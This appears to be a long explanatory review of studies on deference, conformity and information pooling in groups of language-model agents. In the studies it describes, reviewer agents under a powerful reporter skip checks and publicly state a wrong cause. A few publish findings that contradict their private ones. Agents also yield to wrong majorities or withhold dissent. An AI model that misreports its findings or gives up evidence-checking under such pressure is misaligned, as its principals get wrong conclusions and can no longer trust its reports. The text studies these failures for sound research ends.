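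The wrong conclusion was the same in every run, but the reporter was a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating, a senior lawyer without that control, an intern, or an agent with no label. The reviewer was an engineer, a support lead, a lawyer or a report writer. Ten models, four reviewer roles, four reporters and three repetitions gave 480 runs, 120 for each reporter.

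| Reporter | Reviewer opened a relevant record | Reviewer privately wrong at the end | Reviewer publicly blamed the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice-president with power | 78.3% | 35.8% | 20.0% |
| Senior lawyer | 92.5% | 24.2% | 6.7% |
| Intern | 97.5% | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Unlabelled agent | 96.7% | 19.2% | 4.2% |

The gaps in evidence checked and in public blame between the vice-president and each of the other three reporters are too large to be due to chance, but the gaps among those three could be.

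The vice-president's influence seems to have worked mainly by discouraging investigation. Of the 42 reviewers that opened no relevant record, 37 publicly blamed the vendor, compared with only two of the 438 that opened one. Among reviewers that had looked, the share that ended up privately wrong varied little with who the reporter was, from 16% to 21%. Only two of the 120 reviewers facing the vice-president published a conclusion that contradicted their private one, so almost none were hiding what they knew, unlike Harvey's executives at Ozyx. The comparison between reviewers that looked and those that didn't isn't proof, because they chose whether to look, and those that didn't may have been more credulous to begin with.

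The reviewers that faced the vice-president looked better when judged by speed. They closed the incident in 36 minutes on average, compared with 43 to 44 for the others, and missed fewer deadlines.

The models also differed widely. Four of the ten never publicly blamed the vendor when the vice-president did, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning did so in 8 of 12 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6, together more than half of the 24 cases.

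In the main study, the vice-president had both a title and control over the reviewer, so Ma and colleagues did 48 more runs to separate the two. In these runs, the reporter was either a vice-president or an engineer, and either had control over the reviewer or did not.

| Reviewer's public finding was wrong | With power | Without power |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Engineer | 58.3% | 33.3% |

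Power raised the error rate by 25 points with either title. The rate was 8 points lower with the vice-president's title than with the engineer's. But each percentage comes from only 12 runs. Among matched pairs of runs that differed only in power, the run with power was worse in seven pairs and better in one. If power had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Two of the three models were the most susceptible in the main study, and the third, GPT-5.6 Terra, never got the cause wrong. The results suggest, but do not establish, that power matters more than a title.

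The reporter's power may have influenced agents through more than deference. Opening a restricted record used 20 of the 30 minutes available and was visible to management. If the reporter had power, it also added a point of "career risk", and publishing a correction added two more. An agent that skips the check under these conditions may be avoiding a penalty described in its instructions, rather than trusting the vice-president more than the intern. The company gets the wrong finding in either case, but changing the reporter's title would fix only the errors caused by deference.

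An agent may also accept claims from people with no power over it. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* cites a study of an agent that assessed sales leads. When a sales representative with an interest in the outcome contradicted the company's records, the agent nearly always accepted the representative's claim.

### The chair's position and persona

When a chair has the authority to decide, giving another agent the power to overrule it may not help much. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated paper selection at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One agent, the area chair, read a paper, its reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended a decision. A second agent, the program chair, read the same material and the recommendation, then made the final decision. The researchers wrote three vague reviews that argued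 against the conference's real decision and one detailed review that argued for it.

The program chair followed the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. When instructed to decide independently and to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it still followed 891 of 939. One model accounted for 28 of the 48 exceptions. The second level of review therefore changed little, but not all of this agreement is deference, because both chairs read the same paper and reviews and would often have agreed anyway. To find out how often, the researchers would need the program chair's decisions on the same material without the recommendation.

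The prompt given to a chair agent can matter more than the evidence the other agents give it. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a surgical department of seven agents that discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The researchers generated the agents' reports on each case once, reused them word for word, and changed only the prompts of the chair, which makes the ruling, and its deputy. The chair was consultative, autocratic or avoidant, or had no assigned persona, and each version ran three times per case.

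| Chair | Operate now | Surgery planned, now or later | All three runs of a case agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 88% | 90% | 86% |

Nearly every chair eventually planned surgery, so the personas mostly affected its timing. The autocratic chair ordered 0.7 tests per run, the avoidant chair 5.1, and the chair without a persona 2.8.

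The autocratic and avoidant chairs' rulings vary less between runs, but this doesn't show that they are more reliable, because a chair that favours one ruling will repeat it regardless of the case. The autocratic chair chose immediate surgery in 56 of 60 runs. If it had chosen surgery at random at that rate, ignoring the patient, three runs would still agree 81% of the time (0.933³ + 0.067³). The observed rate was barely higher, at 85%. Neither persona increased agreement on a standard measure that corrects for chance. This matters because some clinical systems treat agreement between repeated runs as a sign that a decision is sound.

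One patient, a 75-year-old man, had trouble walking and signs of excess fluid in the brain as well as a compressed spinal cord. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs, which fairly reflected the difficulty of the case. The autocratic chair chose immediate neck surgery every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors also operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse, and they later placed a shunt to drain the fluid.

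Part of the effect is obedience, because the personas came with rules. The autocratic chair's prompt told it to rule quickly and dismiss certain objections. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote versions that described only personality, with no mention of treatments or tests. With these versions, the autocratic chair chose immediate surgery in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%, so more than half of each effect remained. On ten of the cases, the effects also persisted after a change of model and a rewording of the rules.

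"Biased" here means that the rulings shifted away from those of the chair without a persona, not that they were wrong. Each published treatment was one medical team's choice, and the researchers did not treat it as the correct answer. The deputy's prompt also changed with the chair's. When the chair was autocratic, the deputy had instructions to soften its disagreement, and its objections fell from 3.4 to 1.0 per run. The results therefore reflect both changes and don't show how much the rulings would have shifted if only the chair's prompt had changed.

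### When deference is sensible

One reply to these experiments is that deference is sensible when labels reflect competence. People defer to doctors and engineers for good reason, and an agent that ignored every label would throw away useful information. On a yes-or-no question, it is easy to work out when deference is sensible.

Suppose an agent is right with probability *a* and a specialist with probability *s*. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the odds that it is the specialist are

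*s*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *s*)).

These odds are above 1 whenever *s* is greater than *a*, so the agent should yield to a more accurate specialist. For example, an agent that is right 70% of the time should yield to a specialist who is right 90% of the time, because the specialist will be right in 79% of their disagreements. If the agent is right 90% of the time and the specialist 80%, the specialist will be right in only 31% of their disagreements, so the agent should not yield. These percentages change if their errors overlap, but it is still better to follow whoever is more accurate.

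The experiments don't test deference to a real expert, because they arrange for the authority to be wrong. Huang and colleagues' clinician has a prompt that makes it biased, and Ma and colleagues' reporter always blames the vendor. Tang and Lin's specialist always contradicts the model's first answer, which was right roughly 83% to 90% of the time, so the specialist was usually wrong. A real specialist would do better, and deferring to it might well raise accuracy. The experiments show that agents defer to labels that carry no information, and how much harm this does, but they can't show how often deference helps in practice.

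In many multi-agent systems, however, the label carries no information. If every role uses the same model and documents, calling one copy an expert doesn't make *s* greater than *a*. Bai and colleagues cite a study in which specialist roles changed GPT-5's language in simulated cancer meetings but not its decisions. A label is more informative when it reflects a real difference, such as a stronger model, better tools or access to records that the others lack.

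Even a real expert's average accuracy is only a starting point for deciding whether to defer. A reviewer that has read the company's error log knows more about an outage than a vice-president who hasn't, even if the vice-president is usually right. Deference makes most sense when the expert has a better record on the same kind of question and the agent has no practical way to check the claim itself.

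Models seem able to use track records. Batra and colleagues found that a stated track record influenced all three of their small models more than professional status did, and Tang and Lin's models also responded to descriptions of how reliable a source was. An operator could therefore replace a title with the agent's measured accuracy on similar questions. Removing titles without replacing them is risky too, because groups of agents can also fail to make use of a member who really is an expert.

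## Majority pressure over repeated rounds

Agents with no title or claim to expertise can still sway a group if there are enough of them. *Conformity* means moving towards a view because other agents hold it. In Ko and colleagues' study, the agent that made the final decision did much worse once three of its five peers argued for a wrong answer. That agent read its peers' answers only once, but agents in a debate read and revise repeatedly, so each agent that joins the majority adds to the pressure on the rest in the next round.

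Following a majority makes sense if its members judged independently. To show that being outnumbered is enough to change agents' answers, an experiment has to rule out the possibility that the agents saw better evidence or would have changed their minds anyway on reconsidering.

### A moderator who starts on the other side

Huang and colleagues tested whether a majority can persuade an agent that initially disagrees with it. Their agents discuss a new smartphone that overheats and drains its battery, and choose between two plans. Project Bedrock would slow down the processor, and Project Scalpel would patch the software. Analyst agents read customer reviews, about 80% of which mention heat or battery life, and tend to favour Bedrock. Engineer agents read diagnostic logs and find a software bug, so Scalpel is the right choice. In each round, a moderator reads everyone's arguments and states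 a decision. Its decision in the last round is final. The moderator's prompt includes an initial preference but no instruction to follow the majority.

| Group | Majority favours | Moderator initially prefers | Moderator's judgments that matched the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 analysts, 3 engineers | Bedrock (wrong) | Bedrock | 66.6% |
| 7 analysts, 3 engineers | Bedrock (wrong) | Scalpel | 50% |
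| 3 analysts, 7 engineers | Scalpel (right) | Bedrock | 72.5% |
| 3 analysts, 7 engineers | Scalpel (right) | Scalpel | 97.5% |

The researchers ran each condition four times. When the moderator preferred the right plan but the majority preferred the wrong one, the moderator ended with the wrong plan in all four runs. A moderator that preferred the wrong plan switched in three of four runs when the majority preferred the right one. A moderator that preferred Scalpel never switched when most of the engineers agreed with it.

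The two conditions in which the moderator began with Scalpel differ only in the make-up of the group. The moderator switched in all four runs of one condition and in none of the other, a split that would occur about 3% of the time if the group's make-up had no effect. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the standard 95% interval for the switch rate, given four switches in four runs, extends down to 40%.

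Whatever its initial preference, the moderator sided with the majority more often when the majority was right, so the engineers' evidence seems to have had some influence. The percentages in the table are less reliable than the final choices, because the paper describes both four and five rounds per run, and 72.5% of either 16 or 20 judgments is not a whole number. Seven analysts also write more text than three engineers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more supporters from the effect of more text.

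A similar experiment used a false news story that popular outlets had spread widely. Seven agents relied on those outlets and three checked specialist sources. After five rounds, the agent that summarised their findings wrongly judged the story true in six of ten runs.

### Copying answers in proportion to their popularity

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe a model in which repeated exposure to a majority doesn't push a group steadily towards it. Agents count the answers they have read, including their own, and give each answer with a probability proportional to its count. Bayes' rule prescribes this for an agent that treats each answer as a new, independent observation. Zhu and colleagues' theorem about confidence uses the same model.

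Choi and colleagues prove that if an agent is exactly as likely to be right as the average agent it reads, itself included, its probability of being right is a martingale, so the expected value of that probability stays the same from one round to the next. The condition holds when all agents start with the same counts and read everyone's answers.

A single debate can still change the agents' accuracy a lot. Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. In 8% of debates, all five give the right answer, which changes their counts to 8 and 2 and makes each agent right 80% of the time. In 9% of debates, at most one agent is right, and each agent's chance of being right falls to 40% or 30%. The average across all possible outcomes stays at 60%.

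Debate can therefore make a later vote worse. A majority of the five opening answers is right 68.3% of the time, but this falls to 66.7% after one round of debate, because all five agents have read the same answers and tend to be wrong on the same questions.

Choi and colleagues also prove that voting in a large enough group is almost certain to pick the right answer if that answer is the most likely one, even if its probability is below 50%. The guarantee applies only to groups of more than *K*/Δ² agents, where *K* is the number of options and Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. With four options and a gap of 10 percentage points, that means more than 400 agents. A separate theorem covers small groups.

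The researchers then compared voting and debate on seven sets of questions, with five copies of a small model in each group.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the opening answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting supplied most of the gain over a single agent, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. Qwen's result depends heavily on arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six test sets, both methods scored about 73%. With Llama, voting still led debate by 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. When the agents used the larger Qwen2.5 32B, voting and two rounds of debate scored nearly the same on the two sets the researchers tried. Debate did slightly better than voting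 on medical questions when the agents had different professional personas, scoring 84.2% against 82.4%.

Choi and colleagues checked the theorem by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents, which stayed nearly flat. The accuracy of the group's vote sometimes fell more. For Qwen agents on formal logic, it dropped from 54.0% before any debate to 47.6% after five rounds.

More conformity can improve a debate. In one variation, agents had to keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 75.2%. In another, agents had to adopt the majority answer 30% of the time, and the average was 75.8%. Both rules preserve more of the opening vote, but neither did better than using that vote as the final answer.

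### A model in which small majorities grow

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model that physicists use to explain how the atoms in a magnet line up. Each agent chooses between two options, such as buying an investment (+1) and refusing it (−1). The average choice in round *t* is *m*(*t*), which is 1 if every agent buys, −1 if every agent refuses and 0 if the group splits evenly. The next round's average is

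*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(coupling × *m*(*t*) + bias) / *T*].

- *Coupling* is the strength of social influence. Okawa calculates it by multiplying an agent's tendency to conform by the number of other agents whose choices it sees.
- *Bias* is the agents' own lean towards one option. It combines any pull towards the right answer with any prejudice, and a positive value favours buying.
- *T* is the amount of randomness. It corresponds to a model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is.
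- The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged and flattens out for large ones.

While *m* is small, each round therefore multiplies the group's imbalance by roughly coupling/*T*. A small majority grows if this ratio is above 1, but if it is below 1, the group settles near the slight lean that its bias produces.

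Suppose that *T* is 1, the bias is 0.05 and *m*(0) is also 0.05, so 52.5% of the agents initially want to buy.

| Round | *m* with coupling 1.5 | *m* with coupling 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

About 94% of the agents end up buying when coupling is strong, compared with 55% when it is weak. More randomness has a similar effect to weaker coupling. When the randomness *T* is 2 and coupling is 1.5, the group also ends near 0.10, with about 55% of the agents buying.

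Above the threshold, the initial split can outweigh the agents' own bias. With coupling 1.5 and the same slight bias towards buying, if more than about 55% of the group initially refuse, 92% end up refusing.

This formula describes very large groups, and chance matters much more in small ones. Near an even split, *m* varies randomly by about 1/√*N* for *N* agents, or 0.03 for 1,000 agents and 0.45 for five. A lean of 0.05 therefore makes little difference in a group of five. In small groups, the sharp threshold becomes a gradual transition, and groups with identical members can settle on opposite options.

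Okawa tested the model on two tasks with no right answer. Agents chose between neutral symbols such as O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should take on a task. Okawa varied the temperature and pushed the agents towards one option. At low temperatures, a weak push often led nearly all the agents to agree, and higher temperatures reduced this effect. The same pattern appeared in groups that built stock portfolios.

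But agreement at a low temperature isn't proof of social influence. If coupling is zero, the agents ignore each other and the formula reduces to tanh(bias/*T*). A bias of 0.05 then gives an average of 0.05 when *T* is 1 and 0.46 when *T* is 0.1, because less randomness makes each agent pick its favourite more consistently.

Changes between rounds are better evidence, and Okawa used them to estimate how much each model conforms. DeepSeek V3 conformed most, and Llama and the base version of Qwen3 also conformed. The GPT-4.1 models had negative scores, which suggests that they tended to move away from the others' choices. Groups of GPT-4.1 Nano still became nearly unanimous at low temperatures, which fits the explanation that agreement comes from consistency as well as conformity.

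The paper is inconsistent about whether agents conform more or less when they can see each other's confidence. They conform less according to a figure caption but more according to the main text, and the appendix doesn't resolve the contradiction.

### Why the two models give different answers

The models' predictions differ because their agents respond differently to a majority. In Choi and colleagues' model, agents copy each answer in proportion to its popularity, so a 60% majority stays at 60% on average. In Okawa's model, agents can favor the majority answer more than proportionally. With a coupling of 1.5, *T* equal to 1 and no bias, a 60% majority becomes 65% in the next round and keeps growing.

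They also differ in how earlier rounds affect the agents. Choi and colleagues' agents remember every answer they have read, so each new round influences them less than the one before. Okawa's agents respond only to the latest round, and their bias affects them again in every round.

A test by Hao and colleagues helps show which response is more realistic. They constructed four peer answers for each question, varied how many were right, and measured how often the agent then answered correctly.

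| Right answers among four peers | Agent's accuracy | Accuracy if it copied in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 14.0% | 25% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 50% |
| 3 | 89.2% | 75% |

The agent adopted the majority's answer more often than the majority's share of the group would predict, as Okawa's model predicts for strong coupling between agents. Part of this effect may reflect the agent's own knowledge, because it could recognise a right answer once a peer suggested it. The effect can also be weak. In Batra and colleagues' three-agent debates, the opening majority won only somewhat more often than it would have if agents had copied each answer in proportion to its support.

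Agents can conform strongly to the majority even when average accuracy stays flat. If debate strengthens correct majorities on easy questions and wrong majorities on hard ones, the gains and losses can cancel out. Average accuracy then looks like the martingale that Choi and colleagues describe, even though each group is following Okawa's pattern.

### Separating social influence from second thoughts

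Hao and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4o changes an answer merely because it is asked to reconsider, using 1,040 questions on which five copies of the model initially disagreed. Each copy answered again under three conditions, starting from the same opening answer each time. In the first it saw nothing from the other copies, in the second it saw only their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasons.

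Agents that saw nothing from the others still changed 37% of their answers. Without this control, the researchers could easily have mistaken these changes for conformity. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same, 960 (29.3%) switched to another agent's answer when the agent saw the others' answers alone. These switches comprised

- 349 corrections of wrong answers,
- 295 harmful flips from right to wrong, and
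- 316 changes from one wrong answer to another.

The 29.3% probably overstates the effect of the other agents, because an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it if asked again, even without seeing what the others said. A simpler comparison is how often agents changed their answers overall, which rose from 37% to 47% when they could see the others' answers.

Of the wrong answers that agents kept after reconsidering, 49% came from agents whose four peers were also wrong, and so had no correct answer to adopt. Only 11% came from agents facing a correct majority. When at least one peer was correct, wrong agents adopted correct answers more readily than correct agents adopted wrong ones, after adjusting for how many peers already agreed with them.

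Reading each other's reasoning helped individual agents but not the group. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone and 45.9% when they read each other's reasoning. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. The majority was right on 107 questions only when agents read each other's reasoning, and on another 107 only when they reconsidered alone.

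In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model answer difficult questions over three rounds. In separate conditions, the copies debated, reconsidered alone, or read reasoning about unrelated problems. The last condition controlled for the extra text that debaters must read. The table shows how often the final vote was right.

| Questions and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Reconsidering alone |
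|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Academic subjects, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Academic subjects, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Academic subjects, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate never beat reconsidering alone. For Qwen and Ministral, it was clearly worse than the better of the two controls on both sets of questions, while Llama's differences could be due to chance.

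The cause seems to vary by model. With Qwen and Llama, debate increased the share of agents behind the most popular answer by 8 to 21 points compared with reconsidering alone, without making that answer more accurate, which is consistent with conformity. Long or confusing prompts are a more likely explanation for Ministral's collapse in mathematics than majority pressure. Unrelated text alone lowered its score by 17 points, and its agents agreed less after debating than after reconsidering alone. The researchers had also shortened each peer's reasoning, which may have made it harder to follow.

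Qwen's agents gained little from debate on the academic questions. They corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones, but they started with 57% of their answers right, so they had more right answers to lose. These rates would raise their accuracy by only 0.43 × 18.9 − 0.57 × 12.9, or about 0.8 percentage points. That left little for voting to waste, though Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that it wasted some of what individual agents gained.

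Their experiment also gives mixed support to Okawa's prediction about randomness. Raising Qwen's temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 increased the rate at which agents adopted their peers' most popular answer by 3.4 points in mathematics, but lowered it by 4.6 points on the academic questions.

### Groups that start with a wrong majority

Majority pressure does the most damage in groups that start mostly wrong, and average results hide these cases. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu sorted groups of small open models by how many agents were right at the start. On questions about common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and run, while groups that began mostly wrong did so 0% to 32% of the time. The split was similar on a set of science questions.

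In a simple model of the agents' behaviour, the tipping point comes when 36% to 39% of agents start with the right answer. Hu calculated this range from measurements of individual agents, without fitting it to the group results, and it is close to where the groups' outcomes changed. A group can therefore settle on the right answer even when slightly fewer than half its agents start with it. Okawa's formula also predicts this when the agents lean towards the right answer on their own.

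Discussion may not have caused all of these failures. Groups start with a wrong majority on hard questions, where the same agents might also have stayed wrong alone. Batra and colleagues' comparison with solitary reflection is better evidence that debate makes a wrong majority more likely to become unanimous.

Agreement among the others seems to matter as well as their number. In separate tests where one model saw only a count of its peers' answers, a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful flips as a divided one. But a few dissenters may not be enough to prevent a wrong answer. In Hu's groups, a correct minority lost 71% to 100% of the time, although only 5 to 21 questions per test qualified for this comparison. Letting agents see each other's confidence did not change how often groups settled on a wrong answer, which suggests that the effect Okawa's paper leaves unclear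 may be small.

Mixing models did not solve the problem. On the misconception questions, Hu's mixed groups were right 60% to 66% of the time, while their best member alone scored 71% to 77%. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite similar evidence from *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* by Wynn and colleagues (2025). In those debates, agents switched from right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy could fall over time even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, so numbers can't fully explain the decline.

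Mixed groups may still agree less strongly. Okawa compared groups of three copies of one model with groups containing one copy each of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. The average final position ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the groups of copies and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed groups. The tasks had no right answers, so the result shows weaker consensus but not whether the decisions were better.

### Group size and who reads whom

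Larger groups can behave more predictably without becoming more accurate. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Neither word is correct, and nobody asks the whole group to agree, but nearly all populations end up using a single word.

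As the population grew, one word won more consistently, until it won every time the group reached consensus. This took only two agents for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White". The researchers simulated the largest populations from each model's recorded choice probabilities, which closely matched the behaviour of live agents.

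Chance explains much of this pattern. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can spread either word. In a large group, these chance effects average out, so even a weak tendency toward one word decides the result.

Groups may converge on an option that their agents don't prefer individually. Individual Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more converged on "gay". When the options were "her" and "his", QwQ-32B and Phi-4 groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although all four models had nearly the same individual preferences. Testing one agent would not have predicted these outcomes.

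Conforming is the sensible strategy in this game because agents are rewarded for matching each other. Flint and colleagues show how group size affects coordination, so their thresholds don't apply to debates about facts.

In debates, adding agents seems to matter less. Hu found no change in the rate of wrong consensus between groups of 6 and 24 agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna kept the Qwen team at ten agents but varied how many peers each one read. In mathematics, the rate at which agents adopted the most popular peer answer rose only from 69.4% with two peers to 73.4% with nine. On the academic questions, it rose from 77.2% to 85.5%.

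Okawa's formula multiplies conformity by the number of agents each agent reads, so it implies that going from two peers to nine makes social influence 4.5 times as strong. The small increases raise a question about the formula. They suggest that agents respond more to the share of peers behind an answer than to the number, but they don't prove it, because agents that already follow the majority most of the time have little room to conform more.

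In Choi and colleagues' tests, having each agent read only some of the others also had little effect on accuracy, changing it by no more than about one percentage point on average. Accuracy was much lower when one agent was in charge of combining the answers. After five rounds, this arrangement averaged 66.7% with Qwen and 56.7% with Llama, more than five points below a single agent in both cases.

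### Which models conform little

A model's apparent conformity can depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o showed only mild group effects in Flint and colleagues' game, where Llama groups converged on one word almost every time, but it often adopted its peers' answers in Hao and colleagues' debates.

A model may change its answers often without conforming to its peers. On the main set of questions, Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when it merely reconsidered them, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12%. But when three peers backed a wrong answer and one backed the right one, Qwen switched away from right answers less often than GPT-4o did.

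Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and many are small. The more recent models in Qian's committees usually kept their opening positions, so majority pressure may be weaker in current systems. But those committees considered questions of opinion, and Ko and colleagues' results for o4-mini suggest that stronger reasoning doesn't guarantee independence from the majority.

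## Facts and expertise the group fails to use

A group can also choose badly because it fails to use what its members know. Agents may not share the facts that would reveal the right answer, or the group may water down its one expert's advice.

### The hidden profile task

Psychologists use a task called a *hidden profile* to study how groups fail to use facts their members know. In this task, the facts everyone shares favour the wrong option, and facts that only single members hold favour the right one. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example in which three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A, four favour B, and all are equally convincing.

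| | Member X | Member Y | Member Z | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared facts for A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private facts for A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Shared facts for B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total for A and B | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 7 and 4 |

Each member sees three facts for A and four for B, so all three members initially prefer B. A secret ballot before the discussion would have prevented the bad purchase in the constructed investment decision, but here it would produce a unanimous vote for B, the wrong choice. Only sharing the private facts can correct this.

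Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups picked the candidate with the most good qualities. The researchers then split the information about that candidate's good qualities among the members, and told them that others might have different information. Only 24% of groups picked the best candidate when all members' facts favoured the same rival, and 12% when members' facts favoured two different rivals. The researchers had expected disagreement to help, but all seven groups that picked the best candidate with split facts had at least two members who preferred that candidate from the start.

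Shared facts come up more often partly because more members can mention them. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact only one member knows has a 30% chance. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, which makes the private facts even less likely to come up.

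Later studies of people support this account. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups discussed much more shared than private information and found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

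A private fact can fail to change the decision in three ways:

- Nobody mentions it. X lists the advantages of B and leaves out its own two facts about A.
- Someone mentions it but doesn't press it. X states the fact once, nobody responds, and X goes along with the others.
- Someone presses it and loses the vote. X explains why the fact matters, but Y and Z still choose B.

### Hidden profiles in groups of agents

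Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports hidden-profile experiments with the company's own Claude models. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, investments or properties, and then voted, with 400 episodes per model. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option almost every time.

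If a majority means at least three of the four votes, agents voting by coin toss would have succeeded 31% of the time. The other models' groups therefore did little better than chance, and some did worse.

These are therefore group-only errors when measured against the full-information baseline. The results are less informative about agents with partial facts, because Anthropic doesn't report how each would have voted before the discussion. Many agents probably leaned towards the wrong option already, because the shared facts favoured it. If so, the group made an amplified error when measured against the own-information baseline, because the discussion failed to correct the error but didn't create it.

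HiddenBench, an older benchmark that first appeared in 2025, does include that second baseline. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes its current version, which covers 65 tasks and 15 models. Before discussion, agents with partial facts were right 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. After discussion, the average across models was 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Discussion therefore helped in most cases, but far too little to close the gap. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67% in groups and 98% alone with all the facts.

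People had similar trouble on three of the tasks. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 1% to 23%, compared with 73% for agents that had all the facts.

Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups of that model did. Anthropic tested newer models and found that the more intelligent ones did better. Mythos 5's score suggests that capability can eventually help a great deal, but the two experiments used different tasks and scoring rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

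Neither experiment measures how often groups fail in practice, because both use only cases where the shared facts mislead. GPT-4.1 also wrote 57 of HiddenBench's tasks, and the researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually got it wrong with partial facts and right with all the facts.

### Where the facts get lost

To find out where discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 93% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 98%. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the discussions had failed mainly because agents didn't share what they knew.

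Asking agents to share their information was much less effective than forcing them to. GPT-4.1 agents prompted to share everything they knew scored only 47% on the three tasks where a single agent with all the facts scored 73%. In another test, an extra agent summarised after each round what the others had disclosed. GPT-4.1 agents scored only 24% with these summaries, but Gemini 2.5 Flash agents scored 71%, which suggests that without the summaries, the Gemini agents had often mentioned useful facts and then overlooked them.

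Larger groups may leave more facts unused. Accuracy after discussion was 51% with three agents, 32% with four, 28% with six and 2% with seven. The trend is uncertain because each group size had different tasks, often only five.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, examine what happens when an agent privately disagrees with the majority. They asked each agent for a public answer and, separately, for an answer that no other agent would see. Their mathematical model of the discussion has three main quantities:

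- *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority publicly gives the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often such an agent also adopts that answer in private.
- *γ* is the net rate at which visible dissent moves agents to the right answer, after subtracting moves to the wrong one.

If only a few agents are right, their number grows when corrections outweigh losses:

(1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

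Suppose agents that face unanimous dissent always reconsider and end up right 80% of the time. Then *γ* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If *a* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. The correct minority grows when agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, because 0.36 is greater than 0.20, but shrinks when they hide it 70% of the time, because 0.18 is less than 0.35.

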